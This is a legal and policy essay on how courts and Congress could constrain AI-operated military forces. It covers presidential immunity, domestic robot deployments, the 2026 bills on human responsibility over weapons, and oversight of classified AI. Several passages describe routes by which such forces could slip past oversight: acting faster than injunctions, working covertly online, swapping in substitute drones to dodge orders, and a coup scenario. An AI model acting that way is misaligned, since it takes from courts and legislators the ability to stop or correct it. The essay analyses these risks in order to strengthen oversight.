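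Under the ruling, the legal risk of an illegal order now falls almost entirely on the people who carry it out, as Just Security's *The Crisis in Uniform* argues. The order is still illegal, and a judge can still issue an injunction against the secretary of defense. The ruling didn't change the law on damages, because presidents have been immune from those for official acts since 1982.

According to the article, most scholars think the president's subordinates can still go to prison, but they could avoid it in two ways. Courts might extend the president's immunity to them, on the theory that a president cannot act boldly if everyone under him fears prosecution. This seems unlikely, since it would excuse almost anything a president ordered. A pardon would be easier, and it can cover military offenses as well as other federal crimes. The Supreme Court upheld a pardon for criminal contempt in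 1925. A pardon probably cannot end civil contempt, though, and it does not cover state crimes.

Suppose a president orders the killing of a rival. Before the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, both the president and the killer had some reason to fear prison. The president may now have none, while the killer could still be imprisoned unless pardoned. If the president could give the order directly to a drone, there might be nobody to prosecute. Immunity and an obedient AI-operated force would therefore be more dangerous together than either would be alone.

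### Taking the soldiers out

In a foreign war, an AI-operated force might leave nobody able to sue. Smith lost, but he and the soldiers in *Orlando* were at least Americans whom the government had ordered into a war, whereas drones take no oath that such an order could violate. Maniscalco proposes letting service members sit out wars of doubtful legality as "constitutional objectors", so that large numbers of them would press Congress and the president to settle whether the war is legal, but hardly anyone could apply in a force with few soldiers.

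Courts have also generally turned away members of Congress who sue over wars. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a medicine factory in Sudan that American missiles had destroyed, because it considered the reasons for the attack a political question.

Inside the United States, plenty of plaintiffs could sue. California, Oregon and Illinois sued in their own names, and a resident whom a robot had arrested or a shopkeeper whose street it had closed could also sue.

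The states might lack a good legal claim, however. They won on section 12406 because Trump needed their Guard. A president with enough federal robots would not need the states' Guard, so the section would not apply. Kavanaugh predicted a milder version of this, that the ruling would lead presidents to use the regular military more.

In 2025 the administration had a practical reason not to send regular troops. It told the Supreme Court that they were poorly suited to American streets because their job is to win wars with lethal force, while Guard members had local knowledge and community ties. It could more easily defend using robots built for crowd control.

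The Posse Comitatus Act would still forbid using "any part of the Army" to enforce the law without authorization. But in a 1975 case about the siege at Wounded Knee, one federal court read the act as banning the use of military personnel but not military equipment. The government could argue that a robot making an arrest is equipment. A judge might well reject this argument, since officers would still be directing the robots. Until a court ruled, however, the officers could say that they were relying on a reasonable reading of the law.

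Speed is a harder problem. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI systems may act too fast for courts to stop them, which would leave people to seek compensation afterward. The judge in Chicago issued her order five days after the president's, which is quick for a court. A large enough fleet of robots could detain every organizer of a protest in one night and release them by morning. The organizers would then struggle to get an injunction, because in 1983 the Supreme Court held that a man whom Los Angeles police had choked could not get one without showing that they were likely to choke him again.

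O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that AI can act online without revealing that it works for the government. A hacked political campaign could not sue until it knew who had done it.

Interchangeable machines would also make it easier to get around a court order. The government replaced Oregon's Guard with California's in a night. If a judge barred one group of drones from a city, the military could assign another in seconds, so a useful order would have to forbid the activity and cover anything the secretary might send.

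### The people who would remain

An AI-operated force would still have a secretary, some commanders and the companies that built it. Courts could exercise jurisdiction over all of them, and having so few people involved would make it easier to establish who gave an order. In the case over the Oregon National Guard's deployment, nobody told Judge Karin Immergut in open court who had sent the troops. If an AI system logged the commands it received, a judge could order the Pentagon to produce the log, unless the government successfully claimed that it was a state secret.

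The threat of contempt would probably restrain these officials about as well as it does now, which is better than the penalties alone would suggest. The law professor Nicholas Parrillo found in a 2018 study of contempt cases against federal agencies that higher courts almost always blocked fines and jail terms. Agencies still tried hard to avoid a finding of contempt because their officials considered it shameful. But shame might not restrain a few loyalists running a fleet, who could be proud to defy a judge.

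Commanders could not escape a criminal charge just by having software do the killing. Federal law treats a person who willfully causes a crime as guilty of it. If a general ordered an AI-operated fleet to fire on peaceful protesters, the criminal case against the general would be fairly simple.

Courts would find it much harder to hold anyone liable if nobody had meant to break the law. Suppose a robot mistook a flare for gunfire and shot into a crowd. A human soldier who fired without cause could at least face a court-martial. With a robot, the engineer might say the tests had gone well, and the general might say the engineer had approved it. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by soldiers he knew, or should have known, were about to commit them, but it is hard to say what a general should have known about a model that its own developers don't fully understand.

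With no soldiers to hold liable, courts may do best to turn to suppliers, which have money, lawyers and other customers. A judge could forbid a company to update or repair machines that were violating an injunction, and fine it for each day it disobeyed. Winning damages from a supplier would be harder. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The government can also promise to cover a contractor's losses. In November 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis for its part in their abuse at Abu Ghraib, but they had sued 16 years earlier.

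A supplier could also sue. If a president ordered a company to keep an unlawful deployment running, the company would be in much the same position as the steelmakers in *Youngstown*, with an injury that courts would recognize. But it might choose not to sue because it wanted to keep the contract.

If machines built to follow court orders worked, they would comply faster than soldiers, who may need hours to hear of an order and weeks to go home. Officials also could no longer use the excuse that the order had not reached the unit in time.

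### How to find out whether that is enough

The military could test part of this with a drill. During an exercise with several hundred machines, a judge would sign a mock injunction at a time the judge chose, and observers would measure how long the last machine took to stop. Officers playing the government would try to get around the injunction by repeating the Oregon tactic with machines from another state, or by renaming the patrols "protection of federal property". The system would pass if the machines and their substitutes all stopped within, say, an hour, and if an outside expert could tell from the records who gave each command. An hour would still be too slow for an operation that took 40 minutes, so the military would also have to show which operations could wait for a judge.

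Congress could decide before robot forces exist whether the Posse Comitatus Act covers machines, who may sue over an unauthorized war, and whether people harmed by government AI can collect damages. O'Keefe and colleagues list the last question as open. If Congress left these gaps and courts read the existing laws narrowly, the remaining officials and suppliers would have little reason to fear liability.

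A drill could not show whether a president would obey a ruling he hated. The nearest evidence would come from comparing how the government has responded to injunctions against operations of different sizes. Immigration enforcement, surveillance and cyber operations involve anywhere from a few dozen employees to thousands. If small teams had disobeyed courts more often than large ones, even when the stakes and the officials in charge were similar, that would suggest that the courts' power has depended on how many people had to cooperate. If size made no difference, their power would seem to rest on a few senior officials, who would still be in place in an AI-operated force.

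## Can Congress write rules of conduct for military AI?

The Constitution gives Congress the main job of writing rules for the military. Article I lets it "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". The framers took this clause from the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which had also put Congress in charge of "directing their operations". They dropped that phrase and made the president commander in chief. The change suggests that Congress may govern the armed forces but not direct them in battle, although the Constitution doesn't define the boundary between the two.

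### A code that works by punishing people

The main product of this power is the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which Congress passed in 1950 to replace separate codes for the Army and the Navy. It defines the crimes a court-martial can try, which include both civilian crimes, such as murder, and purely military ones, such as desertion and disobeying a superior's lawful order.

Congress has used the rule-making power to control operations as well as life in the barracks. Early in the Civil War, people escaping slavery fled to Union camps, and some officers sent them back. In March 1862 Congress forbade officers to use their troops to return them and required courts-martial to dismiss any officer they convicted of it. Congress has also limited the power of commanders. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided, instead of commanders, whether to bring charges for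 murder, sexual assault and some other serious crimes.

Congress is still revising the code. The U.S. Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 has a section headed "Inapplicability to retired members of punitive articles affecting political speech", which appears to be a response to the Pentagon's attempt to punish Senator Mark Kelly.

The code works by threatening people with punishment, which doesn't deter software. To control how military software behaves, Congress has to make rules about how companies design it, what the Pentagon buys or how commanders use it.

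Congress can, for example, make it a crime for a soldier to kill an enemy who is surrendering, and let a court-martial decide afterward whether the accused saw the raised hands. It could require drones to recognize surrender in, say, 99 of every 100 test cases. It could also forbid the Pentagon to buy drones that fail the test, or forbid commanders to use them where enemy troops are likely to surrender.

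Only the design requirement changes what the drone does, but somebody has to choose the test cases and the acceptable error rate before anyone knows what the war will look like. A ban on purchases does not affect drones the military already owns, or new software for them. A limit on use is the easiest to write, but it is again a rule for commanders, so it works only if they obey it.

The military has built a rule into its weapons before. In 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. Only the president was supposed to be able to release those bombs, but little except the sentry enforced this rule. The committee pressed for better safeguards, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. A pilot without the code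 could then take off with a bomb but could not arm it.

### The dispute that prompted the bills

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, when the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Defense Secretary Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed early results.

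The Pentagon reasonably argued that a private company should not set military policy. That argument also supports having Congress set it, and several Democratic members soon tried to write limits into law.

Contract limits are also weaker than they look. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Under the terms OpenAI published, its models may not direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon could loosen that limit by rewriting Directive 3000.09, its main policy on the subject. A statute would bind the department whichever company it bought from.

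### What the 2026 bills would require

Congress had already passed laws on military AI. LawAI, a research group on AI and law, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense act for fiscal 2026. Many are meant to speed up adoption, and others direct the Pentagon to write its own standards. The 2026 proposals would go further by putting some of the standards into the statute.

Senator Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 4, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam worked on it with him. The bill would require the secretary of defense to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It defines this as the ability to understand the setting in which a weapon operates, to supervise and stop the weapon, and to ensure that it complies with the law.

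The bill's design requirements include a way for operators to intervene, a way to take manual control if an enemy jams the system, and enough information to understand what the system is doing. But the secretary has to meet them only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the bill adds the words "when appropriate given system design" four times. A manufacturer could build a missile with no radio link and then argue that a stop button would not be appropriate for that design.

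The firmest rule in Kelly's bill would bar the military from fielding a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision until the Pentagon's director of operational testing certifies it. But a weapon that had a supervisor in name only might not need the certificate. The bill also defines force as "kinetic", which leaves out cyberattacks.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a bill two days before Kelly, and Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin offered others. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee mostly followed a bill introduced on June 8 by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat. Two days later, the Republican majority accepted that text and large parts of Kelly's bill into the defense bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow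 the technology down.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Kelly's bill | Senate committee's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Designs must enable "ultimate human responsibility" | Staff must exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment, and designs must enable "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Nuclear launch | Left to separate nuclear policy | No rule | AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate |
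| Domestic surveillance | No rule | No rule | Some protection, less specific than in rival Democratic bills |
| Waivers | The deputy secretary can waive most of the senior review for urgent military need | None, but "practicable" and "appropriate" leave room | The nuclear ban is categorical, and the directive's review process becomes law |

The directive calls for weapons that let people exercise judgment. The committee's wording is slightly stronger because it would have the department ensure that people actually do.

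The nuclear ban is the clearest rule in the framework. Members of both parties proposed it in 2023, and it matches a 2022 Pentagon policy of keeping a person involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. But the ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate. If an AI warning system showed 300 missiles ten minutes away, the president would still make that decision, but would be relying on the system's output. Gillibrand's bill would also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. The committee did not adopt that ban, and neither ban clearly covers warning systems.

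The committee's rule would forbid an automated system that could retaliate if an attack left leaders too little time to decide. Two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in 2019 that the United States consider such a system. Their proposal is an argument against any such ban, but the loss seems small because submarines can already retaliate after a surprise attack, and a false alarm in an automated system could start a nuclear war.

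A rule on surveillance would change little unless it forbade something that is now legal. Government agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant. In a letter made public in January 2024, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, acknowledged buying some records of Americans' internet traffic. AI could combine millions of such records into profiles of individuals. A clause that barred only unlawful surveillance would not prevent this, and neither would the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes".

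The House bill would instead have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09. The White House has objected that the bill's language is imprecise. A law like this lets the department write the rule, but Congress can limit its discretion. In 2005 Congress restricted military interrogators to the techniques in an Army manual, which the Army remained free to rewrite. In 2015 Congress extended the restriction to the rest of the government and required 30 days' public notice of any change to the manual. It could require the same notice for changes to Directive 3000.09, or provide that no weaker version takes effect without a new law.

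### Where the defense bill stands

In June the House Armed Services Committee approved its bill 44 to 12 and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Both bills then faced disputes unrelated to AI. On June 30 the House rejected a plan for debating its bill that would also have attached a voter eligibility measure. The House passed the bill on July 22 by four votes.

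Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defense bill on July 14 over objections to the Iran war. The bill got 50 of the 60 votes it needed (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*).

The bill could still pass after that vote. POGO (2026), a group that investigates government waste and abuse, explained in September that the Senate could skip its own debate and negotiate with the House from the committee's text. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include AI limits. The separate funding bill was still a draft in mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was preparing to consider it. At the end of that month, in its memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, the Pentagon still allowed for the possibility that Congress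 would pass nothing on the subject.

Defense authorization bills are normally late. Since fiscal 1977 they have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, which this year would have been November 15. Congress has passed one 65 years in a row, according to the news service Legis1. But this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills still unfinished then will expire.

The AI rules are part of the defense bill, which nearly always passes. But a quarrel over Iran can delay the bill for months, and negotiators can drop the rules in exchange for something else. The negotiators also have to reconcile a Senate text that writes rules into law with a House text that works through the Pentagon's directive, and they could keep both approaches or neither.

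### Does "appropriate" bind anyone?

In 2018 the US government defended the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment", telling other countries that the term is flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. This is a fair point. If 200 drones attack a ship over four minutes, a sailor required to approve every shot would have 1.2 seconds for each, but the same sailor could reasonably spend an hour deciding whether to bomb a house. Kelly's bill allows for such differences by protecting defensive systems that intercept incoming threats, as long as they operate with human supervision.

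Vague rules can also bind people if somebody applies them often enough. The military code has long punished "conduct unbecoming an officer and a gentleman". In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam argued that these words were too vague to support a conviction. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because long military practice and earlier cases had given the words a meaning.

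"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no such history. The directive has been in force since 2012, but it only instructs the department on designing, reviewing and using weapons, and it defines no crime. Kelly's bill also contains no penalty, right to sue or automatic cut in funds. If the secretary decided that one officer supervising 5,000 drones was appropriate, it is hard to see who could get a court to overrule that decision. The testing director could refuse to certify the drones, but the president can dismiss the director, and the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

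The four attributes Harnly used to explain the A-10 dispute also help show how much freedom the committee's framework would leave the Pentagon. The framework would be durable, because the department could not repeal a statute by itself, and it could take effect quickly. But its central phrase is not specific, and everyone responsible for enforcing it works for the president. The ban on retiring the A-10 succeeded because anyone could check compliance by counting the planes.

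Congress could write something closer to the A-10 law. It might bar any system from attacking a target in a populated area unless a named officer has approved that target within the past 30 minutes. This rule would still need more detail, because an officer could approve 300 targets in 30 minutes by spending six seconds on each. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the account. A useful law might therefore also limit how many targets an officer may approve in an hour, as aviation rules limit how long a pilot may fly.

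A precise rule would go out of date faster, and an enemy who knew about the 30-minute rule could keep moving. Congress could partly solve this by setting strict numerical limits for attacks in towns, looser ones for attacks at sea, and an expiry date for all of them.

Congress could also allow waivers, which do less harm to a precise rule than to a vague one. For years it has restricted exports of cluster munitions if more than 1 percent of their small bombs fail to explode. To send Ukraine shells with a failure rate of up to 2.35 percent in 2023, President Biden had to use a separate power to override the limit. The override was public, and members of Congress forced a vote on it, though they lost. If the law had required only an "appropriate" failure rate, he would not have needed to override it.

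### Regulating the force without commanding it

The more precisely Congress writes such rules, the more easily a president can object that Congress is running the war. The Supreme Court has never drawn an exact line between making rules for the military and commanding it. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in a separate opinion that Congress could pass any law essential to fighting a war well, unless it interfered with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Justice Robert Jackson was less definite in the steel seizure case of 1952, writing that the rule-making clause lets Congress "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions".

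The Court came closest to applying the clause to a president's conduct of a war in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). President George W. Bush had set up special military courts for suspected terrorists at Guantánamo Bay. The Court ruled that their procedures violated the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and added that a president may not ignore limits that Congress has properly set under its own war powers. Because trials can be delayed, a rule about them is easier to defend than a rule about attacks.

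Congress can probably require every armed drone to have a stop control, because the requirement concerns equipment and Congress decides what equipment to buy. Rules about equipment can shape a whole kind of warfare. In 1985 Congress barred the Air Force from testing its antisatellite missile against objects in space, and the Air Force cancelled the program a few years later.

The nuclear ban also seems easy to defend, because it leaves the launch decision to the president and only prevents a machine from making it. A president who challenged the ban would be claiming a constitutional right to hand over a power that the Constitution gives to the president. As DiNapoli argues, the commander-in-chief clause may already forbid that.

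The 30-minute rule is a harder case. A president could argue that it controls the pace of a battle, which is a general's job. Congress could answer that its 1862 law also restricted how officers used their troops during a war, and that the 30-minute rule would likewise apply to every battle and choose no targets. Congress probably has the better argument as long as it writes the rule in advance, keeps it general, and allows for self-defense. A law that forbade drones to attack a particular town next week would be much closer to command.

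A court might never decide the question, because few people could sue over a strike abroad. The executive branch's own lawyers would then decide it, and they might tell the president to treat an inconvenient rule as advisory, which the administration has already threatened to do with much milder provisions. A limit built into a weapon's design is harder to ignore in a crisis than one written only in a statute, because a drone that needs an officer's approval before firing will still need it until an engineer changes the software.

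### Would the machines answer to Congress?

Under Kelly's bill and the committee's framework, the executive branch would still control military AI systems. Both require the secretary of defense to ensure that the systems meet certain standards. The commander or operator who supervises a weapon and can stop it is in the president's chain of command. In the city deployment that Congress had refused to fund, an officer could choose not to press the stop button, even if it worked perfectly.

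These rules might strengthen the president's control, because a weapon that people can supervise, interrupt and take over is easier for its commanders to direct. The coded locks of 1962 likewise gave the president more control over nuclear weapons without giving Congress any. The rules are still worth having, since a force that its own commanders could not stop would be dangerous to everyone. But they protect the public from malfunctions much better than from a president who misuses working machines.

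Kelly's bill, however, includes a design requirement that a system "operates consistent with applicable United States law". Read broadly, that law could include the Posse Comitatus Act, a ban on spending or a limit on the length of a war, and a system that obeyed it would be a form of law-following AI. But the same sentence also lists rules of engagement and Department of Defense policy, which the executive branch writes, and it sets no order of priority if they conflict with a statute. Forethought's scenario of a coup with military robots begins with the same omission.

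Congress could fill that gap with a sentence saying that a statute or court order in force overrides any order from the chain of command, and that no system may enter service until tests show that it follows this rule. The system would then be required to obey Congress's laws, but not orders from its members. Congress could not easily let a committee or a single chamber switch a weapon off. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president. If the president vetoed a bill to switch off a weapon, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

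## Can Congress see what classified military AI does?

Congress cannot tell whether a military AI system obeys the law unless it can see what the system does, and much of that is secret. It is often secret for good reason, since an enemy who learned how a drone recognizes missile launchers could disguise its launchers. Congress has ways to learn about secret programs without making them public, but it developed these methods for programs such as stealth aircraft and covert operations, before software made many military decisions.

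### How Congress learns about secret programs

Three committees in each chamber of Congress share oversight of classified military AI. The armed services committees write defense policy, the appropriations committees provide the money, and the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. Their subjects overlap because intelligence programs are often closely tied to military operations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* notes. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon moved much of Project Maven, its video-analysis program, to an agency that belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so all three kinds of committee have some claim to oversee it.

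The Pentagon puts its most sensitive work in special access programs, which can add restrictions such as polygraph tests to the normal rules for classified information. It acknowledges some of these programs and keeps the existence of others secret, according to FAS (2013), a group that tracks government secrecy. The Pentagon must report both kinds to Congress, but a few "waived" programs are so sensitive that only senior members of the defense committees may hear about them.

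Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days. The section also calls for yearly reports on each program's purpose, milestones and cost, although according to a note in the Code, this requirement ended after 2021. The secretary of defense can leave details out of a report to protect national security, but must then give them to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists says eight people are told, but the number could be as high as 12 because the statute also lists two subcommittees.

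Section 119 does not require a new notice when the software inside an existing program changes. The committees might approve a program that sorts satellite images, and two years later the same program might be choosing targets.

The rules for other agencies are stricter in some ways. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires the director of national intelligence to brief Congress at least twice a year on each of the intelligence agencies' equivalent programs. The Code also forbids spending on certain secret programs outside the Pentagon until the head of the agency has briefed congressional leaders.

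The president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. In 2003, after a similarly restricted briefing on surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program because the rules kept him from consulting his staff. In 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees decide who could attend such briefings, and the administration strongly objected. The law that Congress passed the next year left the decision with the president.

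Senators can understand a plan to arm a rebel group without an engineer's help, but they need that help to evaluate a claim that a targeting model is 97 percent accurate. An engineer can ask what the test contained and whether the enemy in it was trying to fool the model.

The Pentagon also controls who may speak to Congress about special access programs. A 2010 Air Force policy, which FAS quotes, forbade employees and contractors to show special access material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from a central Pentagon office. Its replacement allows limited congressional access in some circumstances, according to *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs* (Aftergood, 2017).

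### Staff and technical knowledge

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Majority Staff* (2026) lists 53 people from both parties, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Committee Resolution No. 4* lists 52. These 105 people, including clerks and press officers, oversee a department that spends about $1 trillion a year, or roughly $10 billion per person.

The Republican aide responsible for AI on the Senate committee also covers cybersecurity, information technology, business systems, the radio spectrum and battlefield networks. The Democrats' AI specialist also handles microelectronics and medical research. With so many subjects to cover, even very good aides can't spend a month examining one targeting system.

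Congressional aides also need clearances. Nearly 1.2 million people had access to top secret information in October 2017, and about half of people with such access have historically been contractors, according to *Testimony of Mandy Smithberger, Director of the Center for Defense Information* (2019). Nobody outside the government knows how many people with this access work for Congress, and POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* says there is no public data on which offices have cleared staff. A clearance alone would not give an aide access to a special access program.

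Congress used to have its own technical experts. The Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972, had about 140 full-time staff and cost roughly $22 million a year by the end. In 1988 the office reported that the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield might well fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a war. Congress would need to ask a similar question about an AI-operated force. A new Republican majority stopped the office's funding in 1995 to save money.

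The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has taken over part of this work. Its few thousand employees include a science and technology team set up in 2019 and auditors with security clearances who examine secret programs. The GAO has a legal right to most agency records and can sue for them, but it cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. It is probably the best place to rebuild the missing expertise, because its staff stay when control of Congress changes.

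### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes national security decisions even harder to oversee. The outer box is official secrecy, and the inner box is the AI itself, because even its developers often can't explain why it produced a particular result.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes what Deeks expects Congress to miss. Members may not know why a weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers would also struggle to trace the data that contractors used to train a system.

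Much of this would be true without AI. In April 1990 Cheney, then defense secretary, told Congress that the Navy's secret A-12 attack plane was in good shape. He apparently believed it, but weeks later the contractors admitted that the plane was late and far over budget. Cheney cancelled it the following January, after the government had spent billions. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system "is now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support", according to FAS.

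Secrecy is a larger obstacle to congressional oversight of military AI than the difficulty of understanding how the AI works. Suppose an AI system in a secret program mistakes a water truck for a missile launcher, and a strike kills the driver. If the system were not secret, outside engineers could run it on 10,000 pictures of trucks. Even if they never found out why it made this mistake, they could measure how often it makes such mistakes and tell the military when not to use it. If human analysts in a secret program had made the same mistake, Congress might still never hear about the driver.

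AI makes some parts of congressional oversight harder. A committee with access to the classified records can ask a human analyst what he thought he saw and compare his answer with the video. An AI system may be unable to give a comparable explanation. An update can also change the system's behavior overnight, so last year's briefing may no longer be accurate.

A third obstacle is that contractors own much of the technology. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes an Army memo that called a new battlefield communications system a "black box" because the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army says it has since dealt with the problem. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which the Army licenses to analyze images and other sensor data. Even if Congress won access from the Pentagon, the Pentagon might not have the records.

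### Deeks's remedies

Deeks wants Congress to pass a law that restricts the riskiest national security uses of AI and requires reports on them. She models it on the existing rules for covert action and risky cyber operations, and on the War Powers Resolution's reporting requirements. She would also ban AI from the command of nuclear weapons, set up a joint committee on AI and an expert oversight board, and have the executive branch explain publicly how it plans to use and test AI.

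Patel thinks reporting would be an improvement but doubts that the old reporting models fit. A covert action is a single operation that the president approves, while an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. If it recommends 5,000 targets a week, Congress has to decide which ones it wants to hear about. One workable answer would be to report changes in use, such as the first time the military lets a system choose targets or uses it inside the United States. Patel also questions whether members and their staff could evaluate the information, and thinks public explanations might be boilerplate.

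The joint committee may be the most useful of these ideas. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members found the poorly guarded American bombs in Europe in 1960, had a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" and a staff that specialized in one subject. But it became a champion of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee on AI could likewise become a champion of the AI industry, especially if, as Deeks thinks, competition with China already leaves members of both parties with little interest in oversight.

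Deeks also discusses technology companies as a possible check, but Patel finds this hard to believe because the companies are pushing the military to use AI. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 was a partial exception, since through it Congress and the public learned what the Pentagon was asking for.

### What Congress has required so far

The defense act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. By January 31, 2027, the committee must send Congress a report on how the department will adopt and control advanced AI, including systems that could match people at most intellectual work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. They had found no public sign of it by June 30, though the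 law did not require the Pentagon to announce it.

The same act requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. A team of officials has until June 2027 to design it and until January 2028 to apply it to every "major" system. Commercial developers will probably have replaced their leading models several times by then.

The definition of "major" is a bigger problem. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year within the department, and leaves out those still in research or testing. It would include a program that helps 50,000 clerks write memos but not a system that lets 20 people run 2,000 robots in a city, which would matter far more to Congress. A system is likely to have fewer users the more people it replaces, so Congress should base the threshold on what a system can do.

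Congress has done better at tracking exceptions to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Since the 2024 act, the Pentagon has had to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act added yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act requires an unclassified notice within 30 days whenever officials waive the directive, giving the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues suggest also requiring notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected. But none of these reports would mention a targeting system that officials had decided was not an autonomous weapon.

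The 2027 bills would expand the reporting of failures. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have everyone from soldiers to subcontractors report AI incidents without fear of punishment. An incident could be an accident, a near miss, or a system operating outside its "approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". After the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm it had made the planned fixes before using the system again.

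Investigators in that program could get the system's logs, but Congress would receive only a yearly summary with the number of reports, the main trends and the corrections. If a drone ignored a court order, the summary might count that as one of 340 incidents.

The Senate committee's bill would also create an incident repository and, according to the Arms Control Association, require autonomous weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The record requirement may be the most valuable provision for oversight, because investigators cannot examine records that were never kept. According to its summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee also wants the GAO to review the Pentagon's use of nondisclosure agreements and its protection of whistleblowers.

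The Senate bill relies heavily on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own weapons. The director reports every year to both Congress and the secretary of defense. Under the bill, the office would test autonomous weapons against enemies who adapt to them.

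The administration is shrinking that office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, and the Pentagon's 2027 request would reduce its budget by two-thirds. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other testing and slowed new weapons, and he declared in his January 2026 AI strategy that "speed wins". Some duplication is likely in a department so large, but the services' own testers work for the people who want the weapon. Congress would also be giving a new and difficult job to an office with half its former staff.

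### Withholding money to get information

If the Pentagon ignores a reporting requirement, a committee can issue a subpoena, but enforcing one against the executive branch can take years in court. Congress can get an answer faster by withholding funds.

Congress used its control over spending to press for video of the 2025 boat strikes. After newspapers reported that a second strike in September had killed survivors of the first, members of both parties asked to see the full video. The fiscal 2026 defense act then withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. The week Trump signed the act, Hegseth let members of both committees watch video of the September attack but refused to release it to the public.

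It is hard to know how much the travel money mattered, since Hegseth was also under pressure from the press and from Republicans in Congress. It was a sensible choice, because losing it inconvenienced the secretary without taking ammunition from the troops. But that inconvenience would not force a secretary to reveal something truly damaging.

Congress also knew exactly what it wanted, because reporters had told it about the second strike. A similar condition for AI would have to name something just as definite, such as every instruction commanders gave a targeting system during a particular week. Congress could write such conditions in advance. For example, it could release half of a system's yearly funding only after the GAO confirmed that it had received complete logs for the previous year.

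### Could machines be easier to inspect than soldiers?

Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a blog post responding to a talk Deeks gave in Australia, argues that she is too pessimistic because engineers can build AI systems that explain their decisions when asked. But such explanations can be as mistaken as Mythos 5's reasoning was, so records of a system's inputs and actions are better evidence.

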